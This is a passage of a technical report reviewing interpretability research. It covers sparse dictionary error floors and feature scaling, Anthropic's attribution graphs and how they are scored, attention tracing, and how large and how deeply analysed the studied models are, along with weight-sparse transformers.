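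To test this interpretation, they treated a dictionary's output as a real activation and added known amounts of noise. Their estimates correlated with the amounts added at 0.98 for dense content and 0.90 for introduced error. But the method did not work as expected on sums of random vectors. The split between the parts is therefore plausible for activations that resemble a dictionary's features, but less certain for others.

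The nonlinear part of the error does seem to differ from features that dictionaries haven't found yet, though the measured differences between the two parts are modest. New dictionaries trained on each part left 59% of the nonlinear error unexplained, compared with 54% of the linear error, and the latents for the nonlinear error scored about five percentage points lower in an automated test of interpretability. The nonlinear error still affects the model's performance, since restoring either part to the model recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to that part's size.

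The researchers tried two remedies:

- They kept the dictionary fixed and used a slower search, called gradient pursuit, to choose the active latents for each activation. Total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed.
- They predicted the error from dictionary reconstructions of the components that feed into the layer. Each of these explained between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error and between 6% and 10% of the total error.

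The layer's own reconstruction predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but the researchers warn that this may be misleading because the nonlinear error is partly calculated from that reconstruction. They also suggest adding a small dense channel to the dictionary to capture directions it tends not to learn. That might well lower the unexplained variance, but people still couldn't read what the channel captured, because a dense channel doesn't break its contents into separate concepts.

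### Rare features and how many there might be

Enlarging a dictionary should remove the part of the error that comes from features it hasn't learned yet. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, explain why a concept's frequency determines how large the dictionary has to be to learn it. In the simplest version of their model, every feature is either present or absent, and one latent is enough to represent it. Giving a latent to a feature reduces the average error in proportion to how often the feature occurs, so the best dictionary with N latents covers only the N most common features.

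If the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+a), then summing the frequencies of the features beyond the first N gives an error proportional to N^(−a), the power law researchers observe above the floor. With a = 0.163, the exponent from OpenAI's fit at 32 active latents, learning a feature a thousand times rarer than another requires a dictionary about 380 times as large (own arithmetic). Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet supports the general picture, since its dictionaries learned concepts roughly in order of frequency.

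Rare features also need enough training data. OpenAI trained its largest GPT-4 dictionary on 40 billion tokens, in which a concept that occurs once per billion tokens would appear about 40 times (own arithmetic). The training method also works against such concepts, because once a latent counts as dead, an additional training objective pushes it to reduce the remaining error. Gao and colleagues say that one activation per 10 million tokens is "in some sense" the minimum frequency, though some latents may fall below it.

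People at AI companies have estimated how many features models have, even without an agreed definition of a feature. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei estimates that "even a small model" has perhaps a billion or more. Anthropic found more than 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, which would be about 3% of the total at most. The 30 million probably includes latents that weren't alive, and counting only the 12 million that were lowers the share to about 1% (own arithmetic). OpenAI says that fully mapping the concepts in frontier models may require "billions or trillions of features". A billion is about 60 times the size of its largest GPT-4 dictionary, and a trillion is about 60,000 times (own arithmetic).

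Neither company gives a calculation for its estimate, and OpenAI's thousandfold range suggests an informed guess. Both companies also assume that features can be counted, but a larger dictionary sometimes splits one latent from a smaller dictionary into several more specific ones.

Unexplained variance is a poor measure of how many rare features a dictionary is missing. With 32 active latents, the joint fit predicts unexplained variance of 0.25 for a billion latents and 0.22 for a trillion. These values are this report's own calculations and extrapolate far beyond the data. If a model had a trillion features and each needed one latent, the smaller dictionary would lack 99.9% of them, but its unexplained variance would be only about 0.03 higher.

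### Curved features and newer designs

In the simple model, each feature is a single direction, but some features appear to be curved. For example, researchers have found cyclic concepts represented as circles, where the position on the circle encodes the meaning. Such a curve or surface is called a manifold. When Michaud and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on an artificial circle, the error kept falling slightly as they added latents, because each latent could specialise in a shorter arc. The improvement stopped only after dozens of latents were used on the circle.

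In a larger dictionary, manifolds could take latents away from rare features. Suppose the error on each manifold falls as n^(−b), where n is the number of latents assigned to it. If b is greater than a, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size N. If b is smaller than a, it grows only as N^((1+b)/(1+a)). With a = 0.5 and b = 0.25, a dictionary that is a thousand times larger finds only about 316 times as many features (own arithmetic). In one of the paper's simulations, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were simple. The manifold absorbed so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

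Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave like this, because the true values of a and b are unknown. When they used artificial manifolds whose points also varied in distance from the centre, the dictionaries stopped adding latents early. If real features are like that, curvature may not waste much capacity.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, looked for signs of the activations' curvature in the scaling curves. They analysed 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries covering all 68 layers of the two Gemma 2 models that Engels and colleagues had used. At each layer they estimated how quickly error fell as dictionary size grew. They also measured the activations' curvature and intrinsic dimension (the number of independent ways nearby activations can vary). Error fell more slowly with size at layers where the activations were more curved. This relationship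 predicted results for blocks of layers left out of the fit better than layer depth alone did.

Estimating a floor takes at least three dictionary sizes, which only six of the 68 layers had. Within each model, the layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension also had higher fitted floors. The researchers acknowledge that six layers are weak evidence. Google also varied the length of training with dictionary size, so the curves mix the effects of size and longer training.

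In a cleaner experiment on artificial data, Zaher and colleagues generated 150 manifolds whose curvature and dimension varied independently, and trained dictionaries with 256 to 4,096 latents on each. Among manifolds with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone accounted for 82% of the variation in how quickly the error fell, and curvature alone for 9%. Curvature alone accounted for 51% of the variation in the error that remained at the largest dictionary size, and dimension alone for 23%. The dictionaries reconstructed perfectly flat manifolds almost without error.

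Their explanation is that combinations of a few directions form a flat patch, which can only approximate a curved surface. The gap grows with the square of the distance from the point of contact. But smaller patches fit better, so curvature doesn't necessarily create a permanent floor. If n flat patches cover a surface with d dimensions, each patch has a width proportional to n^(−1/d), and the squared error falls as n^(−4/d). Halving the squared error takes twice as many patches in 4 dimensions, 16 times as many in 16 dimensions and about 1,000 times as many in 40 dimensions (own arithmetic, assuming idealised patches). Zaher and colleagues likewise leave open whether the floor would persist in an infinitely large dictionary.

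There is little evidence on whether a better dictionary design lowers the floor, and no study discussed here demonstrates a lower floor with the number of active latents held constant. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which keeps every latent whose score exceeds a learned threshold, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionaries keep a fixed number. Fits for both designs include a floor, but Zaher and colleagues divided the error by the squared length of the activation and excluded extreme tokens, so their values aren't comparable with OpenAI's. Gao and colleagues found that their design improved faster with size than an older one at 128 active latents, but a steeper curve can still level off at the same floor. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and reduced the error outside that direction, but establishing a lower floor would require the same comparison across a series of dictionary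 sizes.

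## How much of a model's behaviour do attribution graphs explain?

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing how a language model gets from a prompt to its next token. They reported that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method follows the computation through every layer, whereas a sparse dictionary for a single layer describes what a network represents at one point. The method's results therefore come closer to showing how much of a model's behaviour people can explain.

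*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then find its capital, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

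### From a prompt to a graph

The researchers begin by training a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from itself, but a transcoder takes the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so it can stand in for the MLP. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Write x_ℓ for the residual stream at layer ℓ, and E and D for learned matrices:

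- Features at layer ℓ: a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)
- Predicted MLP output at layer ℓ: ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) a_1 + D_(2→ℓ) a_2 + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

Training reduces the squared error of the predictions, summed over all layers, and penalises active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features in total, with about 235 active on each token. Ameisen and colleagues also trained transcoders on a small 18-layer research model. The largest of these had 10 million features, with about 88 active on each token.

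Replacing every MLP with the predictions at once gives a replacement model. This is a much harder test than replacing one layer, because errors build up from layer to layer. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy tokens by using only those that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy.

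To study the Dallas prompt, the researchers run the original model on it, record how far each prediction is from the true MLP output, and add the difference back as a constant, called an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, and the factors that rescale activations between layers. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as Haiku on this prompt. This match isn't evidence of a good explanation, because a bad transcoder would match just as well, with larger error nodes.

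With these parts frozen, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of a source s to a target t is a_s × w_(s→t), where a_s is the source's activation and w_(s→t) is the weight connecting the two on this prompt. These contributions are the edges of the attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs.

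Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is to find the ones that matter. The researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If M is the matrix of these shares, then

B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

adds up the influence of one node on another along paths of every length. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary, but other researchers have adopted them, including in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

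A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, which the researchers group by hand. In the Dallas graph, they grouped related features under labels such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The grouped graph has a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", and "say a capital" also contributes to "say Austin". It also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin". The model therefore seems to use two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time.

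The graph describes the local replacement model, so on its own it provides only a hypothesis about Haiku. The researchers tested this hypothesis by changing features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku produced words that weren't capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

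This is good evidence that the Texas step is real. However, with attention frozen, some direct effects of one feature on another are almost guaranteed to agree with the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's output. In a broader check on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later features and the influence in the graph.

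### Two scores for the same graph

Error nodes show how much of a graph nobody can interpret, and Ameisen and colleagues turn this into two scores. For an output t:

- Replacement score = sum of B(t, e) over all prompt tokens e
- Completeness score = sum of w_v × c_v ÷ sum of w_v, over all nodes v that have inputs

Here c_v is the share of a node's direct input that doesn't come from error nodes, and w_v is the node's influence on the output, with the output counting as 1. Error nodes have no inputs, so every path traced back from the output ends either at a token of the prompt or at an error node. The replacement score is the share of influence that traces back to the prompt.

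A simplified Dallas graph with invented numbers shows how the scores differ:

| Node | Input from tokens or features | Input from error nodes | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output "Austin" | 80% from "say Austin" | 20% | 1 |
| "say Austin" | 40% from "Texas", 40% from "say a capital" | 20% | 0.80 |
| "Texas" | 80% from the token "Dallas" | 20% | 0.32 |
| "say a capital" | 80% from the token "capital" | 20% | 0.32 |

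Every node gets 80% of its input from interpretable sources, so completeness is 0.80. But each path back to the prompt has three steps, and 20% of the influence is lost to error nodes at each step, so the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

Now suppose that the output and "say Austin" received no input from error nodes, while "Texas" and "say a capital" received input only from error nodes. The replacement score would be 0, because no path would connect the prompt to the output, but completeness would still be 0.67 (own arithmetic for both versions). Something like this happened when Haiku refused a malware request whose wording was disguised with scrambled capitals and misspellings. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to its origin.

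For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder's graph scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. A graph built from separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement scores probably differ so much because separate transcoders produce longer paths. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. Keeping 80% of the influence at each of 2.3 steps gives 0.60, and keeping 78% at each of 3.7 steps gives 0.40 (own arithmetic). Both results are close to the measured replacement scores.

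Those results are for one graph, but Ameisen and colleagues also averaged the scores over a set of prompts drawn from ordinary training text, and found large but diminishing returns from adding features. They give no graph scores for Haiku in their text. Haiku's largest transcoder left a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model, so error nodes probably account for more of Haiku's graphs.

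The scores also depend on how much of the graph researchers prune to make it readable, because pruned nodes can count as errors too. For one prompt about an acronym, the default threshold left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70. A threshold that left 236 nodes raised the score to 0.87. The simplified diagrams in the case studies contain even less of the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score them. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring graphs, does score grouped diagrams. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), it counts only influence through features that the user has grouped. Its replacement score can therefore measure something different from the score of the same name in Anthropic's paper.

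### A quarter of which prompts?

The one-quarter figure comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who say that their graphs provide "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though they add that the share is difficult to quantify precisely. The researchers who developed the method also judged the graphs. When they give the figure, they don't say how many prompts they tried, how they chose them or what criteria they used for "satisfying". They describe their published examples as cases where they managed to learn something interesting, so "satisfying" presumably means something similar.

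The one-quarter figure could easily change with a different choice of prompts. While developing the method, the team wrote simple prompts to exercise basic abilities, such as "5 + 3 =" and "The opposite of 'hot' is". If many of the prompts behind the figure were like these, the share might be much lower for legal advice or long programming tasks. It could also be higher for prompts that resemble the successful case studies. Lindsey and colleagues say those cases are undoubtedly a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can detect.

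Attribution graphs sometimes fail because they normally include only active features, while a behaviour can depend on a feature being inactive. In Haiku, features for being unable to answer a question are active by default, and features for well-known people suppress them. To explain why the model makes something up about an unfamiliar person, a researcher has to find out why the "can't answer" features are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues did this by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". This method works when the researcher already suspects which comparison to make, but it is hard to use routinely with tens of millions of inactive features.

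Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful case studies "only capture a small fraction of the mechanisms of the model". Error nodes hide some of the computation, pruning removes more, and the hand-drawn summary leaves out most of what remains. Some of the omitted features are necessary but don't explain the model's specific answer. When the model adds two numbers, for example, many features just mark the prompt as mathematical or make the model more likely to answer with a number.

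The researchers caution that if their method found no sign of a problem in a model, this would be only weak evidence that the model was safe, because they might well have missed one.

### Prompts, tokens, influence and the whole repertoire

The published percentages are shares of different things:

| Share of | Reading | What 100% would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts tried | About 25%, Claude 3.5 Haiku | The researchers found every graph satisfying |
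| Selected next tokens | 50%, 18-layer model | The replacement model always chose the same token as the original |
| Influence in one graph | 61% by replacement score, 18-layer model | No influence on the output came from error nodes |
| Everything the model can do | No reading | People could explain every important behaviour |

Multiplying these figures wouldn't give an overall share, because they come from different models and tests. A high value in one row also doesn't imply a high value in another. A graph could have a replacement score of 1 and still be too tangled for anyone to find satisfying. A researcher might also learn something worthwhile from a graph in which error nodes carry half the influence.

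Each graph explains the choice of one token, so one graph is enough for the answer "Austin" but not for a whole reply. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, a trained eye can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes, and the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours. Validation can take longer. At one to two hours each, the graphs for a 200-token reply would take 200 to 400 hours. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones and one in four succeeds, each satisfying explanation takes four to eight hours (own arithmetic). Graphs for neighbouring tokens probably have a lot in common, which would save time, and software can do some of the grouping, but these estimates don't include the validation experiments.

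The nine case studies on Haiku cover very little of what the model can do. Even if each had involved 1,000 different features, a generous assumption, together they would have covered 9,000 of the transcoder's 30 million, or 0.03% (own arithmetic).

Another approach is to study which connections between features stay the same across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had some success with this on the addition of two numbers from 0 to 99, where they could run all 10,000 problems. For 36 + 59, they found one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. When they suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, so the last digit changed but the approximate size did not.

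Addition is an unusually favourable case, because researchers can list every input and plot exactly when each feature is active. Even so, the team mislabelled many features when they relied on examples from ordinary text. In other areas, they mostly found the fixed connections hard to understand. Many large weights connect features that were never active together in their sample, so those connections may never affect the model's behaviour.

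### The missing explanation of attention

Freezing the attention patterns removes a large part of the computation from the graph. For Haiku to answer "Austin", attention heads have to move information about Dallas or Texas to the end of the prompt. The graph shows the effect of that information once it arrives, but not why the heads attended to the position it came from.

On some prompts, the only interesting question is why the model attends where it does. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", an example of induction, which researchers had already explained in a two-layer model. The graph only connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, it connects the letter B to the answer "B" without explaining how the model selected that option. Ameisen and colleagues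 say the graphs are essentially useless in many such cases. Neither score would reveal the problem, because both are calculated with attention frozen and fall only when influence comes from error nodes.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of the gap four months later. Before the final step that turns them into an attention pattern, a head's scores have a simple form. The score between a position q, which is looking for information, and a position k, which might supply it, is

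score(q, k) = x_qᵀ W x_k

where W is a matrix specific to that head. If each activation x is a sum of features plus an error, multiplying out the formula gives one term for every pair of features. A researcher can then see which pairs made the head attend to that position. The team also calculated how much each head contributed to each edge in the graph.

In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" within those heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. In the multiple-choice example, the heads attended to option B because "correct answer" features were active there. The method also revealed a mechanism the researchers hadn't expected. When Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads responded to a match between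 the fruit and the colour, while others responded to a mismatch. Haiku didn't clearly work out the colour first and then compare it with the question.

The new graphs still have gaps. Kamath and colleagues couldn't fully trace how the "correct answer" features arise, because error nodes hid the inputs from other words. A head's final attention pattern also depends on competition between positions, so a position can matter because the head ignored it. The method doesn't automatically identify such positions.

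The new method also makes comparisons over time harder. To separate the contributions of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues built their graphs from sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of cross-layer transcoders. The alternatives they tried produced graphs dominated by error nodes. With sparse autoencoders, influence through the MLPs is no longer linear, so an explanation may hold only very close to the prompt it came from. A replacement score from these graphs, even a higher one, would not measure quite the same thing as a score from the earlier graphs. The paper presents case studies and does not update the one-quarter figure.

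### Results on open models

Researchers outside Anthropic have reproduced the method without relying on the company's software or models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on two publicly available models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Both models are small, however, and the scores don't measure whether people found the graphs informative.

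In one of the better-controlled comparisons, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Cross-Layer TopK*) trained four kinds of cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B-Base and scored them on the same 100 prompts. Replacement scores ranged from 0.577 to 0.617 and completeness from 0.889 to 0.902. The best design fixed the total number of active features per token, and their distribution across layers was learned in training. The design with the worst reconstruction error still came second on replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its having more active features (452 per token, compared with 360 for the best design), which gave influence more routes around the error nodes.

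The choice of prompts probably makes the results look better than they would on general text. The evaluation used only prompts where the model predicted the next token correctly and that token had not already appeared in the prompt. The second condition excludes cases like the Aunt Sally example, where the model copies an earlier word and the graph doesn't show the mechanism because it treats attention patterns as fixed.

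The results also only partly match Anthropic's. The best transcoder for Qwen3 has about the same replacement score as the Examiner graph (0.62 compared with 0.61), but its completeness is 0.90 instead of 0.80. It also leaves 27% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained, more than twice the error reported for the 18-layer model. Longer paths could produce this combination, as could differences in the prompts or in the details of the calculation. A trend line from 0.61 in 2025 to 0.8 or 0.62 in 2026 would mostly reflect those differences.

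An attribution graph's scores can change with the length of the text and the units used to build the graph. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, built graphs for 300 conversations with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, each with two, four or six turns. Both scores rose with the length of the conversation, and the researchers don't yet know why. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that a graph built from all of a model's original neurons has a replacement score of 1.0. It needs no error nodes because it doesn't approximate anything, but its neurons may be no easier to interpret.

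None of these 2026 studies repeats the one-quarter judgment on a fixed set of prompts, so the figure remains a single rough estimate from 2025 and cannot show a trend. Zhuo and colleagues used 100 prompts that allow a fair comparison between methods at one time, but they measured influence within graphs, not whether a person understood the answer. A second estimate would need the same prompts, the same subject model, judges who apply a written standard and a fairly large sample. If researchers judged 100 randomly chosen prompts in one year and a different 100 in the next, a rise from 25% to 35% could still be due to chance (own arithmetic).

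## How large are the models that have been analysed, and how deeply?

Researchers have trained sparse dictionaries on models with up to about a trillion parameters, but on only one layer of the largest model. Nearly complete accounts of a mechanism, from input to output, exist only for small models or narrow tasks.

### From 512 neurons to a trillion parameters

In October 2023, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which applied sparse autoencoders to a model with one layer and 512 neurons. Nobody knew at the time whether the method would work on a model that people actually used.

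Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model at the time. All three explained at least 65% of the variance there, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. The largest dictionary was eight times the size of the middle one but had only about four times as many live latents (own arithmetic).

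Studying only the middle layer also limited what the team could explain. When Sonnet named the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the five most influential features represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, which look like steps towards "Sacramento". On some other prompts, the features mostly reflected the input or the output, with nothing informative in between. Templeton and colleagues suspect that the relevant computation happened in earlier or later layers.

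OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 followed a few weeks later and also covered one point in the model. A year after that, OpenAI used a dictionary about an eighth of that size, with 2.1 million latents at the middle layer of GPT-4o, to investigate why training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model misbehave more widely (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

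Larger open models came next. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) presented two dictionaries for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The name of Goodfire's download page, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, suggests that they come from layer 37. The team could change R1's answers by strengthening features, but only after the model had written a stock opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". Strengthening some features too much made R1 return to its original behaviour. The team had a hypothesis for each effect but hadn't investigated either systematically.

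The largest model analysed in the table below is Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. Goodfire's undated post *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations from one layer on 3 billion tokens and training a dictionary on them. It shows example features and steering, but reports no reconstruction error or loss recovered.

Three other projects in the table used different methods. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models with very few connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic translated activations into English (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper behind Anthropic's *A global workspace in language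 models* (2026), presents a way to list the words that an activation makes a model likely to produce.

| Date | Subject model | Parameters | What researchers analysed | Main omissions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | One-layer transformer | Very small (512 neurons) | MLP activations | Attention | Goodfire |
| May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Not public | Residual stream at the middle layer | All other layers | Templeton and colleagues |
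| June 2024 | GPT-2 small | About 124 million | A suite of dictionaries | How the model computes and uses the features | OpenAI |
| June 2024 | GPT-4 | Not public | Residual stream at one point | How the model computes and uses the features | OpenAI |
| March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not public | MLPs in all layers, on selected prompts | Why attention heads attend where they do | Lindsey and colleagues |
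| 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | Apparently one layer, two dictionaries | Other layers | Goodfire |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Not public | Residual stream at the middle layer | All other layers | *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* |
| November 2025 | Weight-sparse transformers | Up to tens of millions nonzero | Circuits for 20 tasks, three of them read by hand | Behaviour outside those tasks | Gao and colleagues |
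| Undated, probably 2026 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | One layer | All other layers | Goodfire |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not public | One layer, two-thirds of the way through | All other layers | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
| July 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not public | Words that activations promote, across layers | Most of the model's features | *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* |

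Studies that analyse more than one layer often still cover only a sample of the layers. For *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), researchers trained dictionaries at 6 of the 64 layers of a 32-billion-parameter model. They also averaged the activations over each sentence, so the dictionaries don't describe individual tokens.

### The same poem in two models

Anthropic's researchers have studied how two Claude models complete the same rhyming couplet, and explained the older, smaller-tier model in more depth. The first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and both models can end the second line with "rabbit".

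Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "rabbit" to end the second line of a poem. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model began the second line. Those features then promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. They couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned in the others or the dictionary lacked the relevant features.

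Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the same couplet on Claude Opus 4.6. Their description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description to mention a mouse instead, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. The steering worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". This is good evidence that Opus also plans the rhyme, but unlike the graph for Haiku, it doesn't show which earlier features produced the plan.

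Explanations of small models can also be narrow. In 2022, researchers traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit they found for this one kind of sentence contained more than two dozen attention heads, and they didn't try to explain the MLPs.

### What a curve of parameter counts measures

Analysing a larger model requires access to its weights and enough computing power to run it. Goodfire's main problem with Kimi K2 Thinking was speed. At 100 tokens per second, collecting the activations would have taken about a year. Goodfire modified software designed to serve models to many users and reached 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs. Ten of these machines could finish in six hours, or 480 GPU-hours (own arithmetic).

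That was useful engineering, but the researchers could have trained the same kind of dictionary on a model a tenth of the size. Covering more layers would have taken more work, but a chart of model size by year would look the same. The activations from one layer took up about 33 terabytes, so those from 60 layers would take up about 2,000 terabytes (own arithmetic).

The chart would also omit much of the most detailed work on commercial models, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish their models' sizes. Templeton and colleagues cite safety and competition as reasons for withholding such details about Claude 3 Sonnet.

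Even a published size can be ambiguous. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained further to make R1, is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its parameters on each token. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), it has 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active. A common rule estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. With V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens, the active count gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the total count gives about 18 times as many (own arithmetic).

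### Training models with fewer connections

Gao and colleagues trained new models to be less tangled, rather than trying to untangle an existing one. In an ordinary, "dense" transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to every channel of the residual stream (every number in the vector). Cutting most of these connections makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

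The models had much the same design as GPT-2 and were trained on Python code. After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers also limited activations, so that about one in four was nonzero wherever they applied the limit.

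To measure whether this helped, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it:

- The nodes are individual neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel.
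- The edges are the nonzero weights that connect those nodes.
- An algorithm learns which nodes to delete by minimising the task's loss and the circuit's size together. A deleted node always outputs its average activation over the training text.
- The remaining circuit has to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 86% for the correct token (own arithmetic).

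The interpretability score is the geometric mean of the number of edges in each task's circuit. Two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges would score 100, compared with an arithmetic mean of 505 (own arithmetic), so one task with a very large circuit doesn't dominate the score.

At the same pretraining loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense one. When the researchers deleted the circuits and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the tasks fell sharply, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

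They then interpreted three circuits by hand, which they had chosen because they looked simple. Each took a researcher roughly a day. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

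The circuit for closing nested lists works less reliably, and the researchers could predict how it would fail. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a second head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. A very long list should dilute the average, and the full model did fail to close long nested lists correctly. Adding unmatched brackets in a comment caused the opposite error. The dilution attack also worked on dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they use a related mechanism.

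Even small circuits can be hard to find without knowing the task in advance. The main components for closing strings have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. For nested lists, the main components have 283 connections, and parts that the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217. The researchers think it might be possible to understand the string circuit without data from the task, but that this would probably be difficult for the list circuit.

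### What sparsity costs, and why its curve counts as progress

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Better software could reduce the gap, but they don't expect sparse models ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones. They conclude that it will be infeasible to train an interpretable frontier model this way, or to fully interpret an existing one with this method.

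They plot capability, measured by pretraining loss, against interpretability, measured by circuit size. For a model with a fixed total number of parameters, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse, so it is easy to get small circuits by accepting a weak model.

Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes it more capable and its circuits smaller. The model has more places to put the same number of connections, and each neuron has fewer of them. This shifts the whole trade-off curve, so circuits are smaller at a given capability. The researchers treat this curve as a measure of progress because neither a useless model with tiny circuits nor a capable but opaque one would be an advance.

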